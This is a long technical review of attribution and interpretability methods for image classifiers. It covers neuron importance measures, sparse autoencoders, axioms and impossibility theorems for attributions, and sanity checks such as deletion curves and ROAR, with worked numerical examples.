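Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the measures on an Inception network trained on ImageNet, with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest scores under each measure, switched off each filter individually, and correlated the scores with the fall in the logit. They ran a similar test on a network that judges whether a review is positive or negative. They also used each measure to pick a few filters from the image network, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish five classes using only those filters. The last two columns show the classifier's accuracy, averaged over four sets of classes.

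| Measure | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, reviews | Accuracy, 5 filters | Accuracy, 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |

The correlation of 0.07 is a strong warning against judging a neuron's importance by how active it is. It's less clear what the gap between 0.92 and 0.79 means. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that ablating filters one at a time favours gradient times activation, because it amounts to computing a gradient with a large step. To a first approximation,

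F(h) − F(h with hⱼ = 0) ≈ hⱼ × ∂F/∂hⱼ

and the right-hand side is gradient times activation. Both quantities change one neuron and leave all the others at their values for the finished picture. Conductance also takes into account the earlier part of the path, where the other neurons were less active.

Conductance did best at picking filters for the small classifier, although its lead over gradient times activation shrank from 12 points with 5 filters to 3 points with 20. This result is weaker evidence about explanations, because a filter can help a new classifier distinguish meerkats from toasters without having mattered much to the original network's decision.

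In another test, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters in order of conductance until the predicted label changed. This took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16, and only 3 of the 100 photographs needed more than 10. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the label for only 5 photographs. A few filters out of thousands can therefore determine a prediction, and conductance can be used to identify them. But they don't report this test for gradient times activation, so we can't tell which of the two methods needs fewer removals.

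### When either of two neurons is enough

The measures differ most clearly when neurons are redundant. Take two neurons, a = x1 and b = x2, and a score of min(1, a + b). The score is 1 for the picture (1, 1) and 0 for the black baseline.

| Measure | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conductance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

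Switching off either a or b alone doesn't change the score because the other neuron is enough for the full score. The gradient is zero because a + b is well above 1. Conductance is 0.5 for each neuron because both have a derivative of 1 during the first half of the path. Switching off both neurons lowers the score by 1, which matches the sum of the conductances.

Conductance would be wrong about both neurons in this example if ablation were the standard, but the Shapley value also gives each of them 0.5. A low correlation with single ablations can therefore indicate redundancy in the network or a bad measure.

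Conductance doesn't predict every joint ablation either. The neurons' scores are guaranteed to add up to the change in the class score only when the whole layer is reset to its baseline values. Shrikumar and colleagues tested resetting part of a layer in a classifier of handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from the baseline, and compared the change in the top class's score with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.7 for conductance and 255.3 for the gradient times the difference from the baseline, so following the whole path did not reduce the error. DeepLIFT with its default rules had an error of 145.7. It took 15 seconds for the whole test, compared with 1,083 seconds for conductance with 100 steps.

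A neuron can also have low conductance because its strong effects cancel out. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, therefore split conductance further, into one number for each complete path from a pixel through one neuron per layer to the output. For the toy network, which has a single hidden layer, these are the nine numbers in the table above. In a small digit classifier, they found a neuron that was active on pictures of the digit 3 but contributed little to the logit for 3, because strong positive and negative paths from it cancelled out. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but their search finds the strongest ones without listing them all. It worked on a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths.

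### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron's score is only useful as an explanation if we know what the neuron represents. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes channel 1660, near the end of ResNet-50, which responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. We can't tell from a high conductance alone which of the two was in the picture, and switching the channel off may affect both classes.

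One explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three concepts by giving clocks the activations (1, 0), cauliflowers (1, 1) and beetles (0, 1). Later layers can tell the three apart, although each neuron responds to two of them. The scheme fails only when a clock and a beetle appear together, because they produce the same activations as a cauliflower. It therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur in the same picture.

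Hesse and colleagues split such channels according to the contributions they receive from the preceding layer. For each of the two classes, they averaged how much every channel in that layer contributed to channel 1660. The two lists had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean the same proportions. They then made two copies of the channel, removed from each the connections that mainly served the other class, and added a third channel to subtract whatever the copies counted twice, so the network's output stays the same. Across all the channels they split, the first copy had 114% of the original activation on its own class and −9% on the other. The method needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time.

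Labelling programs have also started to allow for neurons with several meanings. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a concept, generates pictures of it and records how strongly the neuron responds, then repeats this with new concepts based on the earlier scores. One neuron was first labelled "pool table", but "weightlifting" activated it more. The program keeps the scores of all the concepts it tried, so a user can see whether unrelated ones score highly. These labels describe what activates a neuron, and the correlation of 0.07 suggests that this may be a poor guide to its effect on the logit.

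### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder computes its features in two steps:

z = σ(E(h − b)) and ĥ = Dz + b

Here h is the list of the layer's activations, z is the list of feature values and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. E, D and b are learned, and σ sets most of the features to zero. Training minimises the difference between h and ĥ while keeping few features active. In the example with two neurons, a dictionary of three features could have one each for clocks, cauliflowers and beetles. The activations (1, 1) could then mean either one cauliflower or a clock and a beetle. Training favours the cauliflower because it needs only one active feature.

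The reconstruction is never perfect. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this error on DINOv2, a large vision transformer, using eight features per neuron. Their method, also called DUNE, splits each neuron much as Hesse and colleagues did, but finds the groups of contributions by clustering and needs no labels. The parts add up exactly to the original neuron. In the table, coherence measures how similar the inputs that most activate a unit are to each other, and the next column measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation over all the test data.

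| Units | Coherence | Fit of one concept | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The better autoencoders have much clearer units than the original network but lose one to two points of accuracy before anyone switches off a feature. A researcher who ablates features in the reconstructed layer is therefore studying a slightly different network. Training an autoencoder again on the same data can also produce different features. DUNE avoids the loss of accuracy, but several of its units may represent the same concept, and most are at least slightly active on every picture.

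Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that a common measure of whether a feature has a single meaning hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random numbers. The coherence score in the table is partly modelled on this measure, which is a reason to be careful with such scores. The researchers therefore compared features with attributes that people had marked in photographs of birds. They also edited photographs to change only one attribute, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off.

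Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. For TopK autoencoders on the bird photographs, the match improved up to 2,048 features, whereas the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. One reason may be that large dictionaries split a concept such as "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

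Switching features off tests whether the network uses them. Bağcı and colleagues did this with a captioning model. They asked it whether a picture contained a cake, used gradients to rank the units by their support for "yes", and pushed the top units to negative values, a stronger change than setting them to zero. They then checked whether the new caption left out the cake and kept everything else. At several rates of successful removal, DUNE's units preserved more of the other content than the original neurons or the four best autoencoders did. So units with clearer meanings can allow more precise ablations, at least in this model.

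### Features learned from contributions

An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns from activations, so it may devote features to things the network detects but doesn't use. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on contributions instead. Their method, CODEC, computes each channel's conductance for the top logit, keeps the positive values and learns groups of channels, called modes, that tend to contribute together. They applied it to ResNet-50 with 50,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a second set of autoencoders on activations for comparison.

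In every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. In the middle layers, modes learned from contributions also corresponded more closely to single classes. Training used no class labels, but the contributions for a panda photograph are contributions to the panda logit, so they already contain information about the predicted class.

The ablation tests are more convincing. Melander and colleagues took the two modes most closely related to the class "black widow" and removed the 2% of the layer's channels with the largest weights in those modes. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected. A network that kept only the selected channels could recognise black widows and little else. Across classes, destroying recognition of the target class required removing fewer channels when they were chosen from contributions than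 when they were chosen from activations.

The results for ViT-B were weaker. Removing all of a block's MLP or attention output lowers performance by only about 10%, because the residual connections bypass it. Conductance is also incomplete for these parts, since they are not the only route to the logit. Choosing by contribution still worked better than choosing by activation. For the tokens in the deeper half of the network, removing the channels that were most active for a class harmed other classes more than that class. These channels identified the class well but seemed to work against it. The older studies of selectivity found a similar mismatch between a neuron's responses and its effect on the output.

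### Neurons that respond to absence

A neuron may also be active because something is missing from the picture. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the picture lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept and some other input that keeps the activation up. For example, a neuron with the activation ReLU(setter − spaniel) responds to features of an Irish setter as long as there are no features of a Sussex spaniel.

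On a photograph of a setter, a heat map can highlight the setter's snout but not spaniel features that are absent from the picture. Ablation can also miss the role of spaniel features. If a neuron is excited by setter features but inhibited by spaniel features, it outputs zero on a photograph with both, so setting it to zero changes nothing, even though its inactivity may be the reason for a low setter score. Hesse and colleagues suggest computing the heat map for "Irish setter" on pictures of other classes, where spaniel features would have negative values. They also search for the image patches that push a neuron's activation, before the ReLU, as low as possible.

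For each neuron, they pasted such patches into a corner of the 100 photographs that activated it most. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches reduced it only to 2.68. The effect was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. Almost any neuron with some negative weights meets the definition, which makes these counts less striking.

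It is harder to tell whether absences matter for predictions. For every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the researchers took the most important channel and pasted eight of the patches that activate it least along the border. This changed the label in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches also show parts of other objects, which are evidence for other classes. When the researchers allowed activations to fall but not to rise, the rates were 8.2% and 3.5%. Most of the original effect therefore came from added evidence, though suppression had a small but real effect. The researchers consider their estimate of the suppression effect low because they chose the patches for only one channel.

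Missing concepts can matter a lot when the training data are biased. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a colourful patch next to it. A standard remedy penalises the network during training if the heat map for the correct class highlights the patch. With this remedy, the network relied little on the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but it still used the patch's absence as a sign of cancer. When the researchers added patches to the malignant lesions, the network recognised only 17% of them. Also penalising the network when the heat map for "malignant" highlighted the patch raised this to 43%. On pictures without patches, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased pictures.

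## What has been proved about attributions

Researchers can state a requirement for attributions and prove which methods meet it. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to proofs because none of the experimental tests they considered could separate errors in the attribution method from errors in the network or side effects of altering the picture.

### Sensitivity and implementation invariance

Their first axiom, sensitivity, says that if the picture and the baseline differ in only one pixel and have different scores, that pixel must get a nonzero attribution. The gradient fails this test. In the toy network, brightening x1 from 0 to 1 in the picture (0, 0.5, 0) raises the score from 0.5 to 1, but the derivative for x1 at (1, 0.5, 0) is zero because h2 is active. Any complete method passes, since the only pixel that changed must get the whole difference in score. Sensitivity is a weak requirement,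 though, because hiding one pixel at a time also passes, even though it gives x1 and x2 nothing in the picture (1, 1, 1). The axiom doesn't apply there because that picture differs from the black baseline in three pixels.

The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires the same attributions for any two networks that give the same score for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training could have ended with either set of weights, and that the explanation shouldn't depend on which one it happened to find. The toy network has such a twin. For pixel values between 0 and 1, h1 − h2 always equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), so this network gives every picture the same score with two neurons instead of three:

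F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.5 × ReLU(x3)

| Method | Map for (1, 1, 1), original network | Map for (1, 1, 1), rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| LRP, gamma rule (γ = 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |
| LRP, positive-only rule | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |

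The first neuron of the rewritten network is inactive on this picture, so guided backpropagation and LRP pass nothing through it. The gradient stays the same because a function has the same slope however it is written. Integrated gradients also stays the same because it only averages gradients, and so do Shapley values, LIME and RISE because they use only the network's scores.

DeepLIFT passes this test because the network has only one hidden layer. Sundararajan and colleagues give a deeper pair on which it fails:

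- f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

f and g produce the same score for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both scores are 1, but DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Guided backpropagation breaks the sensitivity axiom on the same example. Raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the score from 2 to 1, but the signal that reaches ReLU(x2) is negative, so the method discards it and assigns x2 an attribution of zero.

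Sundararajan and colleagues also list LRP as breaking invariance, which is true of the modified rules in the table. The basic rule, however, is invariant because it amounts to gradient times input, though it fails sensitivity.

The axioms don't single out integrated gradients as firmly as the original paper suggested. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* reports that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves uniqueness under different sets of axioms. Several of these sets include affine scale invariance, which means that the attributions don't change if one shifts or rescales the units of a pixel, for example from 0–1 to 0–255. Whether integrated gradients is the right method therefore depends on which axioms one accepts, and none of them determines the baseline.

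### Splitting a neuron

No measure of a neuron's importance can satisfy implementation invariance in general. Suppose we replace h1 in the toy network with two identical copies, each with a weight of 0.5 in the logit instead of 1. Every picture's score stays the same. Setting h1 to zero lowered the score of (1, 1, 1) by 2.0, but setting either copy to zero lowers it by only 1.0. Conductance also falls, from 2 to 1 per neuron. With five copies, ablating one lowers the score by 0.4, less than the 0.5 for h3, so h3 becomes the neuron whose removal lowers the score most, although h3 itself hasn't changed.

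Dependence on implementation would be a serious defect in a heat map, because both networks receive the same pixels. But neurons belong to a particular network, and for some purposes an explanation should depend on how that network is implemented. Someone who wants to know how a network computes its score needs an answer that changes when the computation changes, and someone who wants to repair the network by removing filters needs to know what those filters do.

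Rankings of single neurons, and comparisons of them between networks, are still weak evidence, since a neuron's score may be small only because training happened to spread a function over several neurons. The effects of whole groups are more robust, since removing both copies of h1 again has an effect of 2.0.

### Why guided backpropagation draws the picture

In a network with random weights, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, regardless of which class is being explained. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves this for a network with one convolutional layer of many random filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer.

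For each patch of the picture, guided backpropagation takes the filters that respond to the patch and have positive weights in the logit, and adds them up in proportion to those weights. Suppose a patch has two pixels and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two respond to the patch (1, 0), and their sum is (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. The first and third respond to (0, 1), and their sum is (0, 2). With many random filters, the components perpendicular to the patch cancel and the component along it remains. Each patch contributes a copy of itself, and the overlapping copies resemble the picture.

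The class can affect the result only through the weights in the logit. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, and the positive weights have about the same average for every class, so the class has little effect. The plain gradient keeps both the positive and negative weights, which average to zero, so the copies of the patch cancel and the map looks like noise.

Small filters make it practical to recover the input image. Nie and colleagues calculate that on the order of a thousand filters of 3 by 3 by 3 weights are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where every hidden neuron takes the whole image as input, even 70,000 hidden neurons produced a worse copy than 64 convolutional filters did.

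The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, whose weights aren't random. Nie and colleagues argue that recovery is only partial in trained networks, because trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges. Their experiments with a trained VGG-16 are consistent with this. They altered a photograph of a panda so that it looked the same but the network classified it as "busby" (a fur hat). The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided map hardly changed. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, guided maps for two randomly chosen classes also differed much less than gradient maps did.

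Nie and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. This conclusion seems too strong for trained networks, because the filters that respond to a patch contribute to those decisions.

### Losing the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) analyses a different weakness of some backward rules. These rules compute the relevance in each layer by multiplying the relevance in the layer above by a matrix. Under LRP's positive-only rule, the matrices have no negative entries. The paper proves that, apart from certain excluded cases, the product of many such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns are all multiples of the same column. The relevance arriving from above then affects only the overall strength of the heat map, not its pattern.

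The main step of the proof shows that the cosine similarity between the two most different columns never falls as the product gets longer. Each column of the longer product is a sum of columns of the shorter one, with no negative weights, so it points somewhere between the columns it combines. The rest of the proof shows that the similarity converges to 1.

For example, suppose every layer has the same matrix, with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2). The table shows how quickly the columns become alike.

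| Layers | First column | Second column | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.800 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

The map still depends on the picture and the early layers, but hardly on the later ones, where the network separates the classes. Experiments that replace the later weights with random numbers can detect this insensitivity to the later layers. The theorem applies in the limit of many layers, so we can't use it by itself to work out how much information a particular network loses. The proof also doesn't apply to rules that pass on negative shares.

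### The impossibility theorems

If integrated gradients gives a pixel a positive attribution, it is tempting to infer that brightening the pixel would raise the score. But x1 and x3 have equal attributions in the toy picture (1, 1, 1), and only x3 affects the score when it changes slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. They make three assumptions:

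- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify.
- The network may be any member of a rich family, which must include networks that behave in a given way near the picture and follow straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.
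- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of pixel values that the user is asking about.

The user must decide from the attributions alone how the score changes when one pixel's value changes within a small range, for example whether it rises or falls. If the user's decision rule is guaranteed to detect a falling score at least 90% of the time, then for some network with a rising score the rule also reports "falling" at least 90% of the time. A weighted coin that lands on "falling" 90% of the time does equally well. "No better than random guessing" refers to this guarantee over all networks in the family, not to the user's success rate with a typical network.

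Three networks that each take a single pixel as input show how this happens. The baseline is 0 and the pixel's value is 0.6. Because there is only one pixel, completeness means its attribution must equal the score at 0.6 minus the score at 0.

| Network | Attribution at 0.6 | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
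| ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.3) | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The first two networks give the pixel the same attribution, but brightening it raises one network's score and lowers the other's. The third gives the pixel an attribution of zero, although its score is just as sensitive to the pixel. Linearity extends the example to whole photographs, because adding any function of the other pixels does not change this pixel's attribution. The general proof works the same way, by fixing the function's behaviour near the picture and changing the function further away until the baseline's score produces the desired attribution.

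The gradient is correct in all three cases, with slopes of 1, −1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably shows whether the score is sensitive to a pixel, provided the change is small enough. Complete methods can fail even for such small changes, because their attributions also depend on how the network behaves near the baseline, far from the input.

A worst-case theorem does not establish whether the same problem occurs in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on each of three sets of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For randomly chosen pixels, they used attributions to predict whether brightening or darkening the pixel would raise the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Predictions from integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance, but so were those from the gradient, SmoothGrad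 and LIME. On simple tabular data, the last three methods sometimes did much better.

These image experiments are a harsh test, since few people would use a heat map to predict the effect of one pixel. But the theorem also covers groups of pixels, so using larger regions doesn't remove the problem in principle. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM and other methods that aren't complete. Complete attributions still divide up the score, which is what they are designed to do.

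### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues leave open one approach, which is to state the question precisely and run the network on altered pictures. For example, the question could be whether increasing a pixel's value by some amount up to 0.05 changes the score by at least 0.01. Suppose the score never changes by more than the pixel's value does. If some increase changes the score by 0.01, the score must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range of increases. Each increase chosen at random from that range then has at least a one in five chance of revealing a difference, so 11 runs detect one at least 91% of the time. A network that ignores the pixel never causes a false alarm, because its score stays the same in every run.

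The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 runs. Exhaustive search is therefore practical only for narrow questions, but a narrow question is often enough. If a hospital wants to know whether blacking out a watermark changes the score for one X-ray, one extra run gives the answer. Masking methods such as RISE also query the network directly and need far fewer runs than exhaustive search, but Bilodeau and colleagues point out that nobody has proved when they are reliable.

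### Rankings of correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether a ranking of features can survive retraining. They want it to have three properties:

- **Faithful:** if one feature has a higher attribution than another in a model, the ranking puts it first.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, without ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the score.)

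Suppose two pixels are always equally bright in the training pictures. One training run might produce the score 0.9 × x1 + 0.1 × x2 and another 0.1 × x1 + 0.9 × x2. Both networks give the same scores on all those pictures, but a faithful ranking must put x1 first for one and x2 first for the other. A stable ranking can't do this because it must be the same for both networks, and a complete ranking doesn't allow ties. This is essentially the whole proof, which Caraker and colleagues also checked by computer. It assumes only that training can produce models with opposite orders of importance.

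The theorem's practical importance depends on how often such reversals happen. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties where the features are interchangeable.

Importance here is defined over a whole dataset, which suits a column in a table, such as income, better than a pixel position in photographs, where objects appear in different places. The result for neural networks depends on training producing both orders of importance. But the short proof also applies to two regions of one photograph if retraining reverses their order, and neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated. An average over models describes what such networks tend to use, not what the network behind a particular prediction used. To explain one prediction, it makes more sense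 to give up stability across retraining.

### Equally good models, different maps

An experiment in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) shows how much maps can differ between models that perform about equally well. The researchers used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. They kept the weights of six pretrained vision networks fixed and trained a small network on top of each to predict the average rating. They repeated this training ten times per network.

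Two of the best models, based on Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, correlated almost equally with the human ratings (0.62 and 0.63). Grad-CAM maps from repeated training of the same network were similar, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Maps from different networks mostly agreed only weakly. When the maps were made by masking pixels, correlations between networks were close to zero, except for the closely related VGG16 and VGG19 (0.35).

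The stability within each network is less impressive because the researchers retrained only the small network on top and left the underlying features unchanged. The networks may disagree because they use different evidence, so their disagreement doesn't show that the maps are wrong. The two VGG models, for instance, seem to have predicted authenticity mainly from picture quality. After the researchers controlled for quality ratings, the correlation between these models' predictions and the authenticity ratings was almost zero, while for the other four it was between 0.15 and 0.24.

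These models predict ratings rather than classes, but the same caution applies to classifiers. Implementation invariance requires two networks to have identical maps only if they give identical scores on every possible input. Similar accuracy is a much weaker condition, so a map from one accurate network is poor evidence of what another network uses, or of what people look at when they make the same judgement.

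## Controlled tests of heat maps

The proofs describe what a method does on every network, or on an idealised one. Experiments are needed to tell whether its maps match what a particular trained network uses. Nobody knows the true attributions for a photograph, so researchers test the maps in three indirect ways. They scramble the network and check whether the map changes, delete the pixels the map ranks highest, or make pictures in which they know what matters.

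### Scrambled networks

A map that explains a network should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two tests on this idea. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the layer that computes the logits and working down to the first layer, and drew a new map at each stage. In the second, they trained a new network on the same training pictures with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training pictures but does no better than guessing on new ones. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps can't be showing what the properly trained network learned about the classes.

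An edge detector, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness, served as a comparison. It uses neither the network nor the training data, yet its output looked very similar to some heat maps, especially those of guided backpropagation.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. This is consistent with the proof that guided backpropagation roughly copies the picture when the filters are random. With shuffled labels, the guided maps changed but still gave positive values to most of the digit.

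Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. Suppose scrambling changes the attributions of four pixels from (4, −3, 2, −1) to (4, 3, −2, −1). The rank correlation of the absolute values is 1, but that of the signed values is only 0.2. A map of absolute values would not show the difference. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the pixel's value (when the baseline is black), so the map of a white digit on a black background always has the digit's shape.

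Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, among other measures, to compare local patterns of brightness. By SSIM, the Grad-CAM maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) is among the papers that criticize scrambling a network from the output down. The early layers still respond to the picture as before until the last stage, so even a perfect explanation of the half-scrambled network could resemble the original map. Passing the test is also weak evidence for a method, because a program that generated a new random map each time would pass perfectly.

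### Different tasks, different verdicts

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test images may cause some of the failures. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, the digit is the only object. A random network may well respond to it, and a trained network should too, so correct maps for the two networks could look alike.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to look somewhere a random one would not:

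- In the first task, they erased the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to tell whether a digit was complete.
- In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the added shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- In the third, they put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

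Guided backpropagation now passed. Its maps differed clearly between trained and random networks, and in the pair task they highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. The plain gradient also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

They tried only these two methods and judged the maps by eye, but the examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation maps never depend on the network. The practical problem remains, because someone looking for a fault in an ordinary ImageNet classifier works with ordinary photographs, and on those the guided maps were the same for a trained network and a scrambled one.

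### Insertion and deletion curves

The deletion test removes regions from the picture, starting with those the heat map scores highest, and the insertion test adds them in the same order to an empty or blurred picture. The class probabilities after each step form a curve, and researchers usually report the area under it. A good map gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

Suppose a photograph of a dog is divided into five regions of equal size. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.05 when every region is hidden. Showing the head adds 0.40, the body 0.25, the legs 0.15, the grass 0.05 and the sky nothing. Map A ranks the regions in this order. Map B ranks them as grass, head, sky, body, legs.

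| Regions deleted or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.485 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.465 |

Map A wins both tests. The contributions simply add up here, so the two areas sum to 0.95 for any map and the tests can't disagree. They can disagree when pixels are redundant. For the toy picture (1, 1, 1), with black as the fill colour, the order x1, x3, x2 has an area of 1.08 in both tests, while an order with x3 first or last has an area of 0.92 in both. Putting x3 between the two redundant pixels is therefore the best choice for insertion and the worst for deletion.

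The fill colour can also decide which map wins, because the deletion test measures which pixels matter compared with that colour. The gradient map of the toy picture ranks x3 first, and the guided backpropagation map ranks it last. If deleted pixels turn black, the two maps tie, with areas of 0.92. If they turn mid-grey, the gradient map wins, with an area of 1.29 against 1.46. Two grey pixels still add up to 1, so turning x1 and x2 grey does not change the network's output.

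Another common objection is that an image with pixels removed is unlike anything the network was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it. In the ordinary deletion test, without retraining, even a random map therefore seems to find important pixels.

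### Removing and retraining

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is the remedy that Hooker and colleagues proposed. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each picture, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

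"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested the effect of retraining the model after removing features, using artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. The worst possible ranking put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when features were removed in this order, which made the ranking look reasonably good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

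They then applied ROAR to ImageNet and to collections of food and bird photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help either. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and another, VarGrad, that takes their variance.

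Squaring the attributions without averaging them made the three basic methods perform slightly better than random. One likely reason is that ranking by signed values puts pixels with strongly negative attributions last, although the network may depend heavily on them.

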